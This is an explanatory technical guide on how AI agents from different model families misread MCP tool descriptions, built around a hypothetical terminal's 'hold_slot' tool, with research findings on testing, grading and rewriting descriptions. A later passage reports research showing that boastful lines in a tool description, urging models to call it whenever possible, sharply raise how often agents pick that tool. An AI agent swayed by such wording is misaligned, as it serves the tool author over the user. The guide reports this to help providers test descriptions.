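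Models could still find the solutions they rarely gave. In the symbolic puzzles with six solutions, the one a model gave least often made up only 4% to 10% of its free answers. When the researchers added facts that ruled out the other five, the models they tested most closely found it in 95% to 100% of requests. This is encouraging for providers because it suggests that a model can have a strong default and still be able to find the alternative, and that one added fact may be enough to change its answer.

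But the models were choosing among correct answers, so the percentages don't measure how often agents share a misreading. The six models are also fairly small, and closed commercial models may behave differently.

### The same copy in the same order

Hou and Tang could often predict which solution would become the default. Their best predictor was a simple search that takes the item with the fewest possible values first, tries its values in the order the prompt lists them, and stops at the first complete solution. They fixed the predictions in advance and compared this search with one that takes items in name order, using new symbolic puzzles. Where the two searches reached different solutions, the models' answers matched the first search 26 to 45 percentage points more often than the second. The search leaves a good part of the answers unexplained, and the models may not use the same procedure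 internally.

If many models follow the listed order, a provider that sends them all the same list pushes them towards the same answer. When the researchers reversed the order of the values in the logic puzzles, the share of answers matching the solution predicted from the new order rose by 30 to 52 points in all six models. Reshuffling the symbolic puzzles for each request spread the answers more evenly, raising the researchers' measure of spread by 28 to 43 points. Asking the models to choose at random changed that measure by at most 3 points, apparently because the list and its order stayed the same.

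The order that determines the agents' choice doesn't always come from the text. On calendar problems, five of the six models favoured the earliest feasible meeting time, and shuffling the participants, days and busy periods didn't make the answers more varied in any of them. At the loading yard, the same tendency could send all forty agents to the first free slot.

Agents can also pick up a shared misreading from text their developers copied. Suppose a software company sells many carriers the same instructions, which include the line "hold spare slots early and let them lapse". Agents built on unrelated models would then treat the terminal's holds as free, while agents whose carriers wrote their own instructions might not. Testing several models on the description alone wouldn't reveal this, because the misreading comes from the shared instructions.

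*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a related process called interpretive lock-in, in which people reuse a model's interpretation in later documents and datasets until it becomes the standard meaning and crowds out the others. The paper's broader term, *ambiguity collapse*, covers any case in which a model picks one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion people would normally have to settle it.

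They sort the risks into three levels. At the process level, people get less practice at interpreting and lose their say in what terms mean. At the output level, the answer hides alternative readings or presents the model's value judgement as neutral. At the ecosystem level, effects build up over many uses. Besides lock-in, these include monoculture, in which all models choose the same meaning, and miscommunication, in which models choose different meanings and their users don't notice.

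The paper is conceptual and measures none of these risks. It also excludes terms with one clearly correct sense, and "hold" arguably has one here, namely whatever the terminal bills for. The ecosystem level is still useful for thinking about protocols because it covers both uniformity and disagreement between models. If all forty carriers' agents treat holds as free and the terminal does not, there is monoculture among the carriers and miscommunication with the terminal.

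### Evidence that models fail differently

To test tool use, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, gave five models 830 questions to answer with a library of 4,450 functions. They checked whether the models got the same questions wrong using Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The result was 0.246, which they call "fair" but somewhat low, and they conclude that different models tend to fail on different questions.

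For a shared resource, though, "fair" agreement (a kappa of 0.246) is not very reassuring. If each answer counts only as right or wrong, Fleiss's kappa is the same quantity as the error correlation r in the previous section. For forty carriers and an average misreading rate of 10%, r = 0.246 gives a standard deviation of 6.2 misreadings, more than three times the 1.9 for independent errors.

The number also doesn't apply directly to descriptions. Wang and colleagues gave their functions names such as function_987 so that the models couldn't guess a function's purpose from its name. This removed one of the main ways a convention learned in training could mislead several models at once, and may have lowered the agreement. In more than half of the failures, the agent's search never turned up the right function, so the agent couldn't have misread its description. Two models may also fail on the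 same question for different reasons, which kappa doesn't measure.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a clearer case of models interpreting the same text differently. Researchers had a panel of separately trained models apply rules that Anthropic wrote to guide its own models. The panel disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit in 85% of the scenarios.

These results may be compatible with the evidence for shared defaults. Models plausibly agree when one usage dominates their training text and disagree when usage is rare or contested. The Chinese sentences fit this pattern, since the models agreed on the one about protecting the weak and split over the one about the old man. If the same is true of tool descriptions, obscure jargon would mostly cause scattered errors, and shared misreadings would come from common words that a provider uses in an unusual sense, such as "hold".

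### The four causes in hold_slot

Suppose thirty of the forty carriers treat holds as free, and the terminal starts looking for the cause by sorting the carriers by model. Twenty use models from one family, and eighteen of them misread the description. The other twenty are spread over three families, and twelve of them misread it. The shared family seems to make the misreading more common, but it can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of the other carriers make the same mistake.

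Next, the terminal shows the name and description to people and asks what an unconfirmed hold costs. It doesn't ask its own staff, because they already know the answer. If most office workers outside the freight business say it costs nothing, the wording misleads people as well as models. If dispatchers from other ports get it right, the description depends on trade knowledge outsiders lack.

The terminal can test whether the word "hold" is responsible by trying a version called `assign_slot`, with the description "Assigns a loading slot until confirmed", which gives no more information about the price. If far fewer models in all four families then assume that the slot is free, the word caused the assumption. If the number hardly changes, the models are probably assuming that anything without a stated price is free, and choosing a different word won't fix that.

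Finally, the terminal checks the context in which agents read the description. Its tool list may place `hold_slot` directly after a free search tool and well before the paid booking tool, which could make a hold look like another free step before booking. The terminal can reorder the list and ask the same models again. It can also ask the carriers whether they bought their agents' instructions from the same supplier.

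The terminal may not be able to tell whether misleading wording or a training convention caused the mistake, because people and models have probably learned the same everyday sense of "hold". But one sentence about who pays and for how long would address either cause. If the mistake comes from a supplier's instructions, the terminal should also contact the supplier, because an agent told that holds lapse may keep following that instruction even after the terminal corrects the description.

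## Testing a description on several models before release

To catch misreadings before carriers complain, the terminal can give the description of `hold_slot` to the models that carriers are likely to use and check what each one takes a hold to mean. It should do this before release. The server accepts the same call under either reading, so the terminal can't tell from a successful call which reading a model used. The test has to identify each model's reading, which takes five steps.

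### Step 1: Write the intended meaning as scenarios

The provider first writes down a few situations whose outcome it knows.

| Scenario | Correct outcome |
|---|---|
| A carrier calls `hold_slot` at 9:00 and does nothing more. Who has the slot at 18:00, and what does the carrier owe? | The carrier has the slot and owes for nine hours |
| A carrier holds two slots and confirms one. What happens to the other? | The hold stands, and the carrier keeps paying for it |
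| A carrier holds a slot, and then its truck breaks down. What should its agent do? | Release the slot |

Someone who knows the billing system should write down the outcomes before any model answers. They should also make the same calls on a test server and read the invoice, since a description that misstates the billing could pass every later step. If two employees disagree about an outcome, the terminal has to settle its rule first.

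The first scenario asks what the carrier owes, which hints that it owes something. The terminal should therefore also run scenarios as tasks. An agent gets an instruction such as "Get truck 14 loaded on Thursday morning, and keep our options open" and works against the test server. Afterwards, the terminal counts the holds the agent left open. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents on live MCP servers, scores agents by effects in a similar way. Ordinary software checks whether the agent called a suitable tool with acceptable arguments and in an acceptable order. Such checks must allow for more than one right way to do a task, and 15.5% of the benchmark's 4,651 checks on tool effects accept two or more interchangeable tools.

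### Step 2: Choose models and harnesses by expected traffic

The terminal can ask carriers which models their agents run on and test the ones that will send the most calls, with at least two from each major family. Testing one model per family isn't enough, since the smaller and larger Qwen models that Mo and colleagues tested settled on opposite readings of the same phrase. Results from one family may also not apply to another. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how strongly they affected each model's responses, and the rankings were nearly unrelated across families. The correlation between Phi-3 and Llama 3 70B, for example, was 0.12. Two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o mini, correlated at 0.44, so models in the same family can still respond quite differently.

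The harness also affects which cases a model solves. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran a Qwen model on 570 cases, three times in each of two harnesses, and counted a case as solved in a harness if at least two of the three runs succeeded. The results differed between harnesses on 134 cases, or 23.5%. The model solved 75 of these only in the first harness and 59 only in the second, so the totals differed by 16 cases. Some of the variation is presumably chance, but a test in one harness could easily miss a failure that appears in another.

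A harness can also change what the model receives after the call. In *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, Patodiya (2026) passed 18 prepared tool results through four Python frameworks for building agents. In 13 cases a framework lost or altered a distinction that receiving software might need, for instance by turning a separate data field into plain text. Google's framework passed all the main checks. The official conformance tests don't cover these changes because they check only as far as the protocol message. If the terminal put the price of a hold in a data field of its reply, some carriers' software might not find it.

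### Step 3: Vary the request, the tool order and the position of the description

Running one prompt twenty times mostly measures how models respond to that prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, gave six open models questions in five domains, with five wordings of each question and tools that could help answer them. For the molecule questions, a tool could compute the exact answer, so the model only had to call it. For three of the models, they also tried three descriptions of the same tools. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model called a tool, with the gap between the highest and lowest shares across the five question wordings in brackets.

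| Model | First description | Second description | Third description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% (43 points) | 97% (7 points) | 88% (34 points) |
| Phi-4 | 50% (27 points) | 94% (6 points) | 64% (30 points) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% (22 points) | 100% (0 points) | 98% (11 points) |

Moving the description into the system message, the general instructions that a model receives before the user's request, also changed call rates under individual wordings by as much as 51 points. After the move, Qwen3-8B called a tool for every molecule question under every wording, while the gap between wordings for Llama-3.1-8B grew from 22 to 52 points.

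A provider can't rely on testing only the hardest wording, because the order of difficulty varies between models. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ranked the five wordings by how often each led to a call, the six models' rankings barely agreed (at most 0.13 on a scale where 1 is full agreement).

These numbers measure whether a model calls a tool, not how it interprets the tool's purpose, and the models are fairly small. Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters or more called the tool under almost every wording. The gaps also disappeared on the molecule questions when three models used their built-in format for tool calls, but on questions about financial tables, Mistral-Small-24B's call rate in that format still ranged from 28% to 90%. The study is a good reason to vary the prompt, though it can't predict how often agents will misread a hold.

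The order in which tools are listed seems to matter most when their text doesn't settle the choice. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two small models choosing between identical listings picked the first one more often, by 72 percentage points. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reordered a list of 15 tools and found no consistent preference for its beginning or end. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) suggest a reason for the difference. When all the tools could do the job, order alone determined Qwen3.7-Plus's choice in several comparisons, but when only one tool could meet the request, all five models tested picked it, even when it was listed second. Order may similarly affect how models read an ambiguous description.

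The terminal test uses five phrasings of a scenario, two tool orders and two harnesses that put the description in different places. Each model gets 20 runs, one for each combination, and the description stays the same throughout.

### Step 4: Record which reading each run took

A record of passes and failures can't show whether two models made the same mistake. For the first scenario, the terminal can ask for the answer in two fixed fields, one for who has the slot and one for whether the carrier owes a charge, with "yes", "no" and "can't tell from the text" as the options for the second. Ordinary software can then sort the answers. The "can't tell" option is important because `hold_slot` doesn't mention a price, so an agent that chooses that option has understood the description correctly.

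Asking models whether the description is ambiguous works less well. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote programming tasks to make them ambiguous and asked models to pick out the ambiguous ones. Only about half of the tasks the models flagged were ambiguous, the same as if they had flagged every task, because each ambiguous version had a clear original. The models also rarely identified the ambiguous part without further help. Those tested date from 2023 to January 2025, and newer ones may do better.

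The models' programs were more revealing. On one set of tasks, two programs that GPT-4 wrote for the same task behaved differently in 14% of comparisons when the task was clear and 28% when it was ambiguous. A provider probably learns more from how a model's interpretations vary over repeated runs than from its assessment of the text.

### Step 5: Compare the models and decide

| Result | Decision |
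|---|---|
| All families mostly take the same wrong reading | Fix the text |
| One family takes it and the others don't | Fix the text and tell that family's developer |
| Wrong readings vary between runs and models | Look at reliability before changing the text |
| The errors cluster in one harness, tool order or position | Change the order, or tell the harness developer |
| Many runs answer that the text doesn't say | Add the missing fact |
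| No run misreads the text | Check that there were enough runs and enough different models |

Suppose the terminal tests six models from three invented families, A, B and C, with 20 runs each. The tables below show three results it might get for the first scenario. "No misreading" includes answers saying that the text doesn't give the price.

**All families misread the text alike**

| Model | No misreading | Hold is free and lapses | Terminal must confirm | Other |
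|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| A2 | 3 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| B1 | 4 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| B2 | 1 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| C1 | 5 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| C2 | 3 | 16 | 0 | 1 |

Here the models treat the hold as free in 96 of the 120 runs. At that rate, about 32 of the 40 carriers would do the same. The terminal should fix the text, since three developers are unlikely to retrain their models for one terminal.

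**One family misreads the text**

| Model | No misreading | Hold is free and lapses | Terminal must confirm | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B1 | 2 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 3 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| C1 | 19 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C2 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The severity depends on how many carriers use family B. If half of them do, about 18 carriers will treat holds as free, well above the 12 that jam the yard. If only four do, about five will. The terminal should fix the text in either case, because this is the quickest remedy and probably won't hurt the other families. It should also send the scenario and results to the developer of family B, since the same misreading could affect other providers' tools.

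**The errors are scattered**

| Model | No misreading | Hold is free and lapses | Terminal must confirm | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 13 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A2 | 14 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B1 | 13 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B2 | 14 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C1 | 12 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C2 | 14 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

This result has the same 80 passes and 40 failures as the previous one, so the terminal couldn't tell them apart by pass rate alone. About five of the forty carriers would treat holds as free, which wouldn't jam the yard, but a third of all runs still go wrong. The terminal should run the same models on a control, a tool whose description spells everything out. If the models also fail on the control, the trouble probably lies in the models, the harness or an overlong context. If they pass, the original description is too vague to suggest any one reading, and the terminal should rewrite it after all.

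The first and third results also differ in how often models make the same mistake. When two runs from different models are both wrong, they have the same wrong reading 89% of the time in the first result and 33% of the time in the third, about what we would expect if three wrong readings were equally likely.

The terminal needs to test several descriptions to find out whether the models' errors coincide more often than their separate error rates predict. Suppose it tests ten tools, gets the first result for `hold_slot`, and finds no errors on the other nine. Leaving out the stray errors, A1 is wrong in 17 of its 200 runs (8.5%) and B1 in 15 of 200 (7.5%). If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong about a randomly chosen tool 0.085 × 0.075 = 0.64% of the time. Instead, both are wrong 0.85 × 0.75 = 64% of the time on one tool in ten, or 6.4% overall, which is ten times the predicted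 rate and is due entirely to one sentence in the `hold_slot` description.

### What a test without failures can show

If a model misreads a description with probability p, the chance of n independent runs without a misreading is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 59, this is 4.8%. So after 59 runs without a misreading, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%.

| Clean runs | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
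|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Twenty clean runs are therefore enough to rule out a strong default misreading in one model, but not an occasional one. Even 299 runs may be too few for the parameter that tells agents how to declare dangerous cargo, because a single error there could cause harm.

The runs also have to be independent. Some settings make a model choose the most likely text every time, so sending it the same prompt 59 times reveals little more than sending it once. Varying the prompts helps, but only within the range that the terminal tries. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much the accuracy gap between pairs of models varied with the wording of the molecule questions. Using ten wordings instead of five increased that variation by a median factor of 2.9.

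Repeated runs on one model give little evidence about others, so to generalise across models the terminal has to count models instead of runs. Even if its six models were a random sample of all those in use, six clean results would show only that fewer than 39% of models misread the text by default. If models in the same family always read alike, the six models count as only three independent cases, and the limit rises to 63%. Getting the limit below 5% would take 59 independent families, far more than the terminal could find. Once each model has had its 20 runs, spare money is usually better spent on another family than on more repeats.

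### Finding the ambiguous word from a model's uncertainty

A failed test shows that a description misleads models but not which word causes the problem. Alsamarneh and Alhussein (2026), in *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation*, used a model's own uncertainty to look for the source of ambiguity. They trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B to turn requests into commands for a network switch and tested it on 198 requests with controlled amounts of ambiguity. For example, one request mentioned the port "serving our core switch uplink" without saying which port that was.

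As a model writes, it gives each possible next piece of text a probability p. The entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how widely the model spreads those probabilities, and is zero when the model is certain. Alsamarneh and Alhussein calculated the entropy of each word in the commands, separating the fixed keywords of the command language from the values a user must supply, such as a port number.

Requests with missing values tended to raise the entropy of the value words, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.54, or 0.85 when the model also received a template of the command. Unclear task descriptions tended to raise the entropy of the keywords, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.54. An operator could compare the entropy of the value words and the keywords to decide whether to supply a value or rephrase the request.

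The terminal could try something similar by asking a model who has to confirm a hold. If the model gives "the carrier" and "the terminal" equal probability, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two options, and the word "confirmed" needs clarifying. But suppose the terminal asks what an unconfirmed hold costs, and the model gives "nothing" a probability of 97% and "a fee" 3%. The entropy is only 0.19 bits, and it would be just as low if "nothing" were correct. Entropy measures uncertainty, so it can't reveal a misreading that every model makes with confidence, and that kind is the most likely to jam the yard.

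Alsamarneh and Alhussein acknowledge that agreement between a model's samples can't reveal errors the model makes consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this problem on factual questions, using four models and a detector based on how much the meaning of a model's answers varied. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on errors the model repeated every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports 0.58 for a similar detector on questions about common misconceptions. The belief that a hold is free is arguably a similar misconception.

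Adding a second model can expose some of these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer every time. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, where two small models each wrote six programs per problem. On problems where at least half of the programs failed, at least five of the six shared the same wrong behaviour in 31% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. This fell to 6% when each model wrote three of the six programs.

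The terminal will probably benefit less. A program can go wrong in countless ways, but a hold has only a few plausible meanings, so different models can easily choose the same wrong one. If they all choose it confidently, combining them doesn't raise the entropy either, and the terminal needs a correct answer from a source other than a model.

### Automatic scores and model graders

Automatic description scores are cheaper than a test on six models. The MCP registry Glama introduced one in April 2026. *Tool Definition Quality Score (TDQS)* (punkpeye, 2026) describes it as a rating from 1 to 5 on each of six dimensions. According to Shree's *Why Most MCP Tools Fail Silently And How to Measure It*, software first extracts simple facts, such as the number of parameters, and rejects tools without a description. A language model then rates the rest and briefly explains each rating. Of about 362,000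 tools, 73.5% reached the top two of four tiers.

The score would probably reflect part of the problem with `hold_slot`. One dimension, behavioural transparency, measures how well a definition discloses what the tool does when an agent calls it, and a missing price should lower that rating. But this dimension, the registry's weakest with an average of 2.90, makes up only 20% of the total. If the total is a weighted average, a tool with a 2 for behavioural transparency and a 4 for everything else gets 3.6, enough for the top tier. Providers should therefore read the separate ratings, as Shree also recommends.

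A more basic limit is that the score measures the definition, not the tool's behaviour, so an outdated promise of free holds could still score well. *RubricRefine* (2026) shows the danger with a related method, in which a model checks an agent's planned calls against criteria drawn from the tool documentation. The checks raised success from 71% to 83% when the documentation was sound, but did more harm than good when the researchers replaced the parameter names with generic ones. The paper warns that a high score shows only agreement with the documentation and shouldn't decide a release by itself.

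Model graders may also make the same mistakes as the models they grade. A grader that treats holds as free will miss that the description lacks a price, and may mark "the carrier owes nothing" as correct. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared graders on 5,003 judgements of essays, chat replies and other texts that people had already rated. One grader, Jev, is a specialised model that only returns probabilities for permitted answers. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, three ordinary language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors too. Some of this agreement may reflect unwritten conventions among the human raters, particularly for something as subjective as essay quality, but it still gives little reason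 to trust a second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

Expected outcomes written by people avoid this problem. The correct answer to the 9:00 scenario comes from the terminal's billing system, and software can detect that "owes nothing" doesn't match "owes for nine hours" without interpreting the word "hold". If the terminal needs a model to sort free-form answers, it can give the model the expected outcome and have a person check a sample.

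However, the scenarios only cover misreadings that somebody thought of. The terminal's staff may never wonder who is supposed to confirm a hold, because they have always known. The task runs can catch some of what the scenarios miss, since an agent that keeps waiting for the terminal to confirm will show up in the log even if no scenario covers that case. The terminal could also have a dispatcher from another port write a few of the scenarios.

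## Rewriting a description and releasing the change

If most models in the test panel misread `hold_slot`, the terminal has to write a better description and get it to forty carriers' agents. It won't find many good examples to copy. Hasan and colleagues scored six components of each of 856 tool descriptions from 103 MCP servers.

| Component | What it should contain | Descriptions with a defect |
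|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does and returns | 56.0% |
| Guidelines | When and how to use the tool | 89.3% |
| Limitations | Constraints, and cases where the tool fails | 89.8% |
| Parameter explanation | What each input means | 84.3% |
| Length and completeness | At least three or four sentences | 79.1% |
| Examples | Samples of correct use | 77.9% |

Three models from different developers scored every component from 1 to 5, and an average below 3 counted as a defect. By this measure, 97.1% of descriptions had at least one defect. Official servers from companies such as GitHub and PayPal did not differ significantly from community servers. PayPal's invoice tool, for example, had the description "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

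The requirement for examples hardly affects the total, even if it seems too strict. Only 26 of the 856 descriptions passed on purpose, guidelines, limitations and parameters together, and 25 of those also passed on examples. A more serious limit is that the models didn't compare the text with the tool's code, and neither does Glama's automatic score.

In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code across 10,831 MCP servers. They had GPT-4o mini look for problems in each pair and sorted the problems into 18 types.

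| Group | Defect types, with the number of cases |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Wrong parameter meaning (3,449), unclear boundaries (1,137), undeclared behaviour (931), behaviour that doesn't exist (572), wrong parameter type (203), inconsistent behaviour (72) |
| Functionality | Repeated tool names (7,894), confusing account of the function (3,572), no indication of when to use the tool (2,972), confusing indication of when to use it (1,583) |
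| Completeness | No account of return values (3,093), no parameter description (1,285), missing side effects (773), no parameter type (14) |
| Conciseness | Irrelevant details (2,904), too many technical terms (467), useless qualifiers (324), repeated account of the function (154) |

The two studies disagree about how common omissions are. Wang and colleagues found missing side effects, the closest match for an unmentioned hold fee, in only 773 cases, while Hasan and colleagues found inadequate limitations in nine descriptions out of ten. The difference probably comes from the standard applied, since a rubric that requires a thorough account of limits fails many texts in which a small model flags no problem. The exact rates therefore mean little. The 3,449 wrong parameter meanings are more worrying, because a better model would follow a wrong explanation just as closely.

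### What fuller descriptions achieve

Hasan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the descriptions of the 202 tools in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six domains. To keep the model from inventing examples and limitations, they first ran the tools on requests that should succeed and others that should fail, and gave it the logs. Four models then attempted the tasks with the new descriptions.

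Success rates rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points across the four models, and the number of steps per task rose by a median of 67.46%. Success rates rose in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and domain and fell in 4.

Those four drops are weaker evidence of harm than the percentage suggests. Judging by the published success rates, three of them amount to one task each. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 solved five fewer of 55 web-search tasks, but the researchers had also replaced the benchmark's search service. Some of the gains are uncertain too, because for three of the four models, the results with the original descriptions came from an earlier study.

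The researchers ran both versions themselves only for Qwen3-Next-80B, so its results are the cleanest evidence for rewriting. The model's success rate rose from 15.58% to 21.21%, and its average number of steps fell by about a quarter. These results come from a shorter rewrite, containing only the purpose, guidelines and limitations, because the full one would have overloaded the model's context.

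Hasan and colleagues also removed parts of the rewrite to see which ones mattered. The table gives success rates in per cent for five combinations of model and domain.

| Description | Finance, GPT-4.1 | Navigation, GPT-4.1 | Code repositories, Qwen3-Coder | 3D design, Qwen3-Coder | Web search, GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| Full rewrite | 57.5 | 31.0 | 18.2 | 21.1 | 18.2 |
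| Without examples | 55.0 | 26.7 | 21.2 | 21.1 | 12.7 |
| Purpose and guidelines | 67.5 | 20.0 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 12.7 |
| Purpose and limitations | 47.5 | 24.5 | 18.2 | 21.1 | 16.4 |
| Purpose and examples | 62.5 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 26.3 | 10.9 |
| Purpose and parameters | 40.0 | 20.0 | 6.1 | 15.8 | 18.2 |

No combination was best everywhere. Leaving out the examples made no statistically significant difference, but each domain had so few tasks that the test could easily have missed a real difference.

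The finance column shows how extra text can hurt. The finance tools include the stock-price tool whose description never named its date parameters. The rewritten guidelines included an instruction a model couldn't have guessed, to set the end date one day later than expected because the tool returns prices only up to the previous day. But the rewritten limitations included the remark "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability". GPT-4.1 mini had copied an unresolved conflict from the documentation into the description, where the calling agent couldn't resolve it. A provider that uses a model to draft descriptions should look for such sentences and resolve the conflicts itself.

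### Wording that attracts calls without becoming clearer

A provider can also measure the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues tested how each group of defects affects a model's choice of tool. For ten types of server, they wrote descriptions that were good or poor in one respect, replaced the tool names with random identifiers, and gave GPT-4o mini 100 requests per type. The requests ranged from "Read file." to detailed instructions with a full file path.

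| Quality of the description | Chosen when good | Chosen when poor |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 17.8% | 6.2% |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% |

Functionality mattered most for the shortest requests, and completeness mattered more as requests became more detailed. The accuracy result is harder to interpret because the model couldn't see the code, so it had no direct way to tell an accurate description from a false one. It may have favored the accurate versions because they were more specific, in which case it would also have favored false descriptions that were specific.

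In a second test, Wang and colleagues took ten groups of five real servers with equivalent functions and rewrote one description in each group to meet their standard. GPT-4o mini chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. They don't report how often the model chose that server before the rewrite, so part of the advantage may have existed already. The test also measured only which server the model picked, and a model can pick `hold_slot` while still treating holds as free.

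Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* that editing a description can make models choose a tool much more often without making its function any clearer. They offered models two tools that did the same thing and changed only one description, testing both orders. When they added that the tool was "the most effective function for this purpose" and that models should call it whenever possible, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used it more than seven times as often as the other. Adding an example, a longer text and claims about maintenance and popularity raised the ratio to more than eleven.

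None of this helped the models use the tools. GPT-4.1 called the tools correctly in 81.0% of cases when the two descriptions were identical and in 78.9% when one contained the boast. The published version, *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, extends the comparison from 10 models to 17.

The terminal should judge a new description by whether agents give the right answers to its scenarios and leave fewer holds open. If it judged by the number of calls, it would keep the boast, and agents that call `hold_slot` whenever possible would hold more slots they don't need.

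A provider that keeps editing descriptions against the same test can overestimate the improvement, even if the test is a sensible measure. Agentic AI Foundation's *The Tool Abstraction Problem* reports that Arcade, a company that builds MCP tools, cut errors in its nightly tests about tenfold by editing descriptions alone. That improvement is far larger than the one Hasan and colleagues found, and it comes from a vendor's own tests. Repeated editing may partly fit the text to the test questions, so the terminal should set aside a few scenarios and use them only on the final version.

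### Telling similar tools apart

A description can be clear by itself and still fail next to a similar one. In *JTPRO*, Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues (2026) describe two tools with overlapping descriptions, `get_all_countries` and `get_countries_list`. A model preparing an investment analysis chose the general tool, `get_all_countries`, when it needed `get_countries_list`. The fix added a short rule to each description, directing general requests to `get_all_countries` and investment requests to `get_countries_list`.

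JTPRO finds such rules automatically. An agent attempts requests whose correct tool calls are known, and software records where its calls differ. A model then proposes changes to the descriptions involved and to the agent's general instructions, and the method keeps those that improve results on separate examples. In a test with 500 tools, it changed only 55 descriptions, and GPT-5's share of fully correct calls rose from 62.7% to 74.4%. Some of that gain may come from the changes to the general instructions.

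In a test with 124 business tools, GPT-5 picked the right tool 94% of the time before any edits but got the entire call right only 69% of the time. After the edits, these figures rose to 96% and 85%. Many of the tools had similar parameters, such as dates, so JTPRO moved the rules they shared into the agent's general instructions. The terminal can't edit its customers' instructions, but it can explain dates in the same words in every tool.

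Rules that compare tools also work best when one party controls the whole list. The terminal can explain when to use `hold_slot` instead of its own search tool, but it doesn't know which tools from other companies a carrier's agent has loaded.

### Learning from what the tool does

The people who built a tool may have forgotten how it behaves or never written it down. *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recover missing documentation by using the tools. In its method, called ToolObserver, an agent attempts real tasks. An editor model then reads the record of calls and results and rewrites the descriptions, and the agent tries again with the new text. When many tasks use the same tools, the editor works through the records in batches and keeps the rules that recur across several of them.

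The method worked well on simple functions. When the researchers removed the parameter information, agents kept calling the tools without arguments and solved none of the tasks. After ToolObserver rewrote the descriptions, they solved 86%, compared with 95% with perfect documentation.

ToolObserver helped much less when a single result revealed little about the tool. In one test, the tools were chess engines of different strengths, and GPT-5 chose the best engine 25% of the time without documentation, 29% with ToolObserver's descriptions and 100% with correct ones. A competing method, Play2Prompt, wrote a vague description of the strongest engine and a precise one of the second strongest, and the agent always picked the second strongest. Improving only some descriptions can therefore lead agents to choose the wrong tool.

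The fee for a hold would be especially hard to discover this way, because the tool's reply doesn't mention it. If the terminal uses ToolObserver, it should give the editor model the invoices from its test server along with the calls. The same records would also help reveal when the billing has changed but the description hasn't.

### The new text for hold_slot

The terminal's new description has five sentences, each of which removes a particular misreading.

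| New sentence | Subject | Misreading it removes | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves one loading slot for the carrier as soon as the call succeeds. | Effect | The terminal still has to confirm the hold | 13 |
| The hold does not expire; it lasts until the carrier confirms or releases it. | Duration | An unused hold lapses by itself | 14 |
| The carrier pays for every hour of the hold, even if no truck comes. | Cost | A hold is free, or costs money only if the carrier uses the slot | 14 |
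| To end the hold, call confirm_slot to book the slot or release_slot to give it up. | Ending the hold | Booking another slot, or doing nothing, ends the hold | 16 |
| Do not use it to look up available slots; find_slots does that at no charge. | When not to use it | Holding a slot is a harmless way to check whether it is available | 15 |

The new description is 72 words long, up from 6. The harness normally includes it in every model call, so an agent that needs ten calls for a task processes 660 extra words. One forgotten hold would do more harm than that. But if the descriptions of all thirty of the terminal's tools grew as much, every call would contain almost 2,000 extra words, and the important ones would be harder to find. Simple tools, such as the one that returns the gates' opening hours, don't need five-sentence descriptions.

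The description leaves out the hourly rate because it would become wrong whenever the price changed, and agents with an old copy would keep using it. The terminal can supply the rate in a typed field instead.

The fifth sentence still allows a carrier to hold spare slots. The carrier may have good reasons to pay for one, and it decides whether the cost is worthwhile. The description only has to make clear to the carrier's agent that there is a cost.

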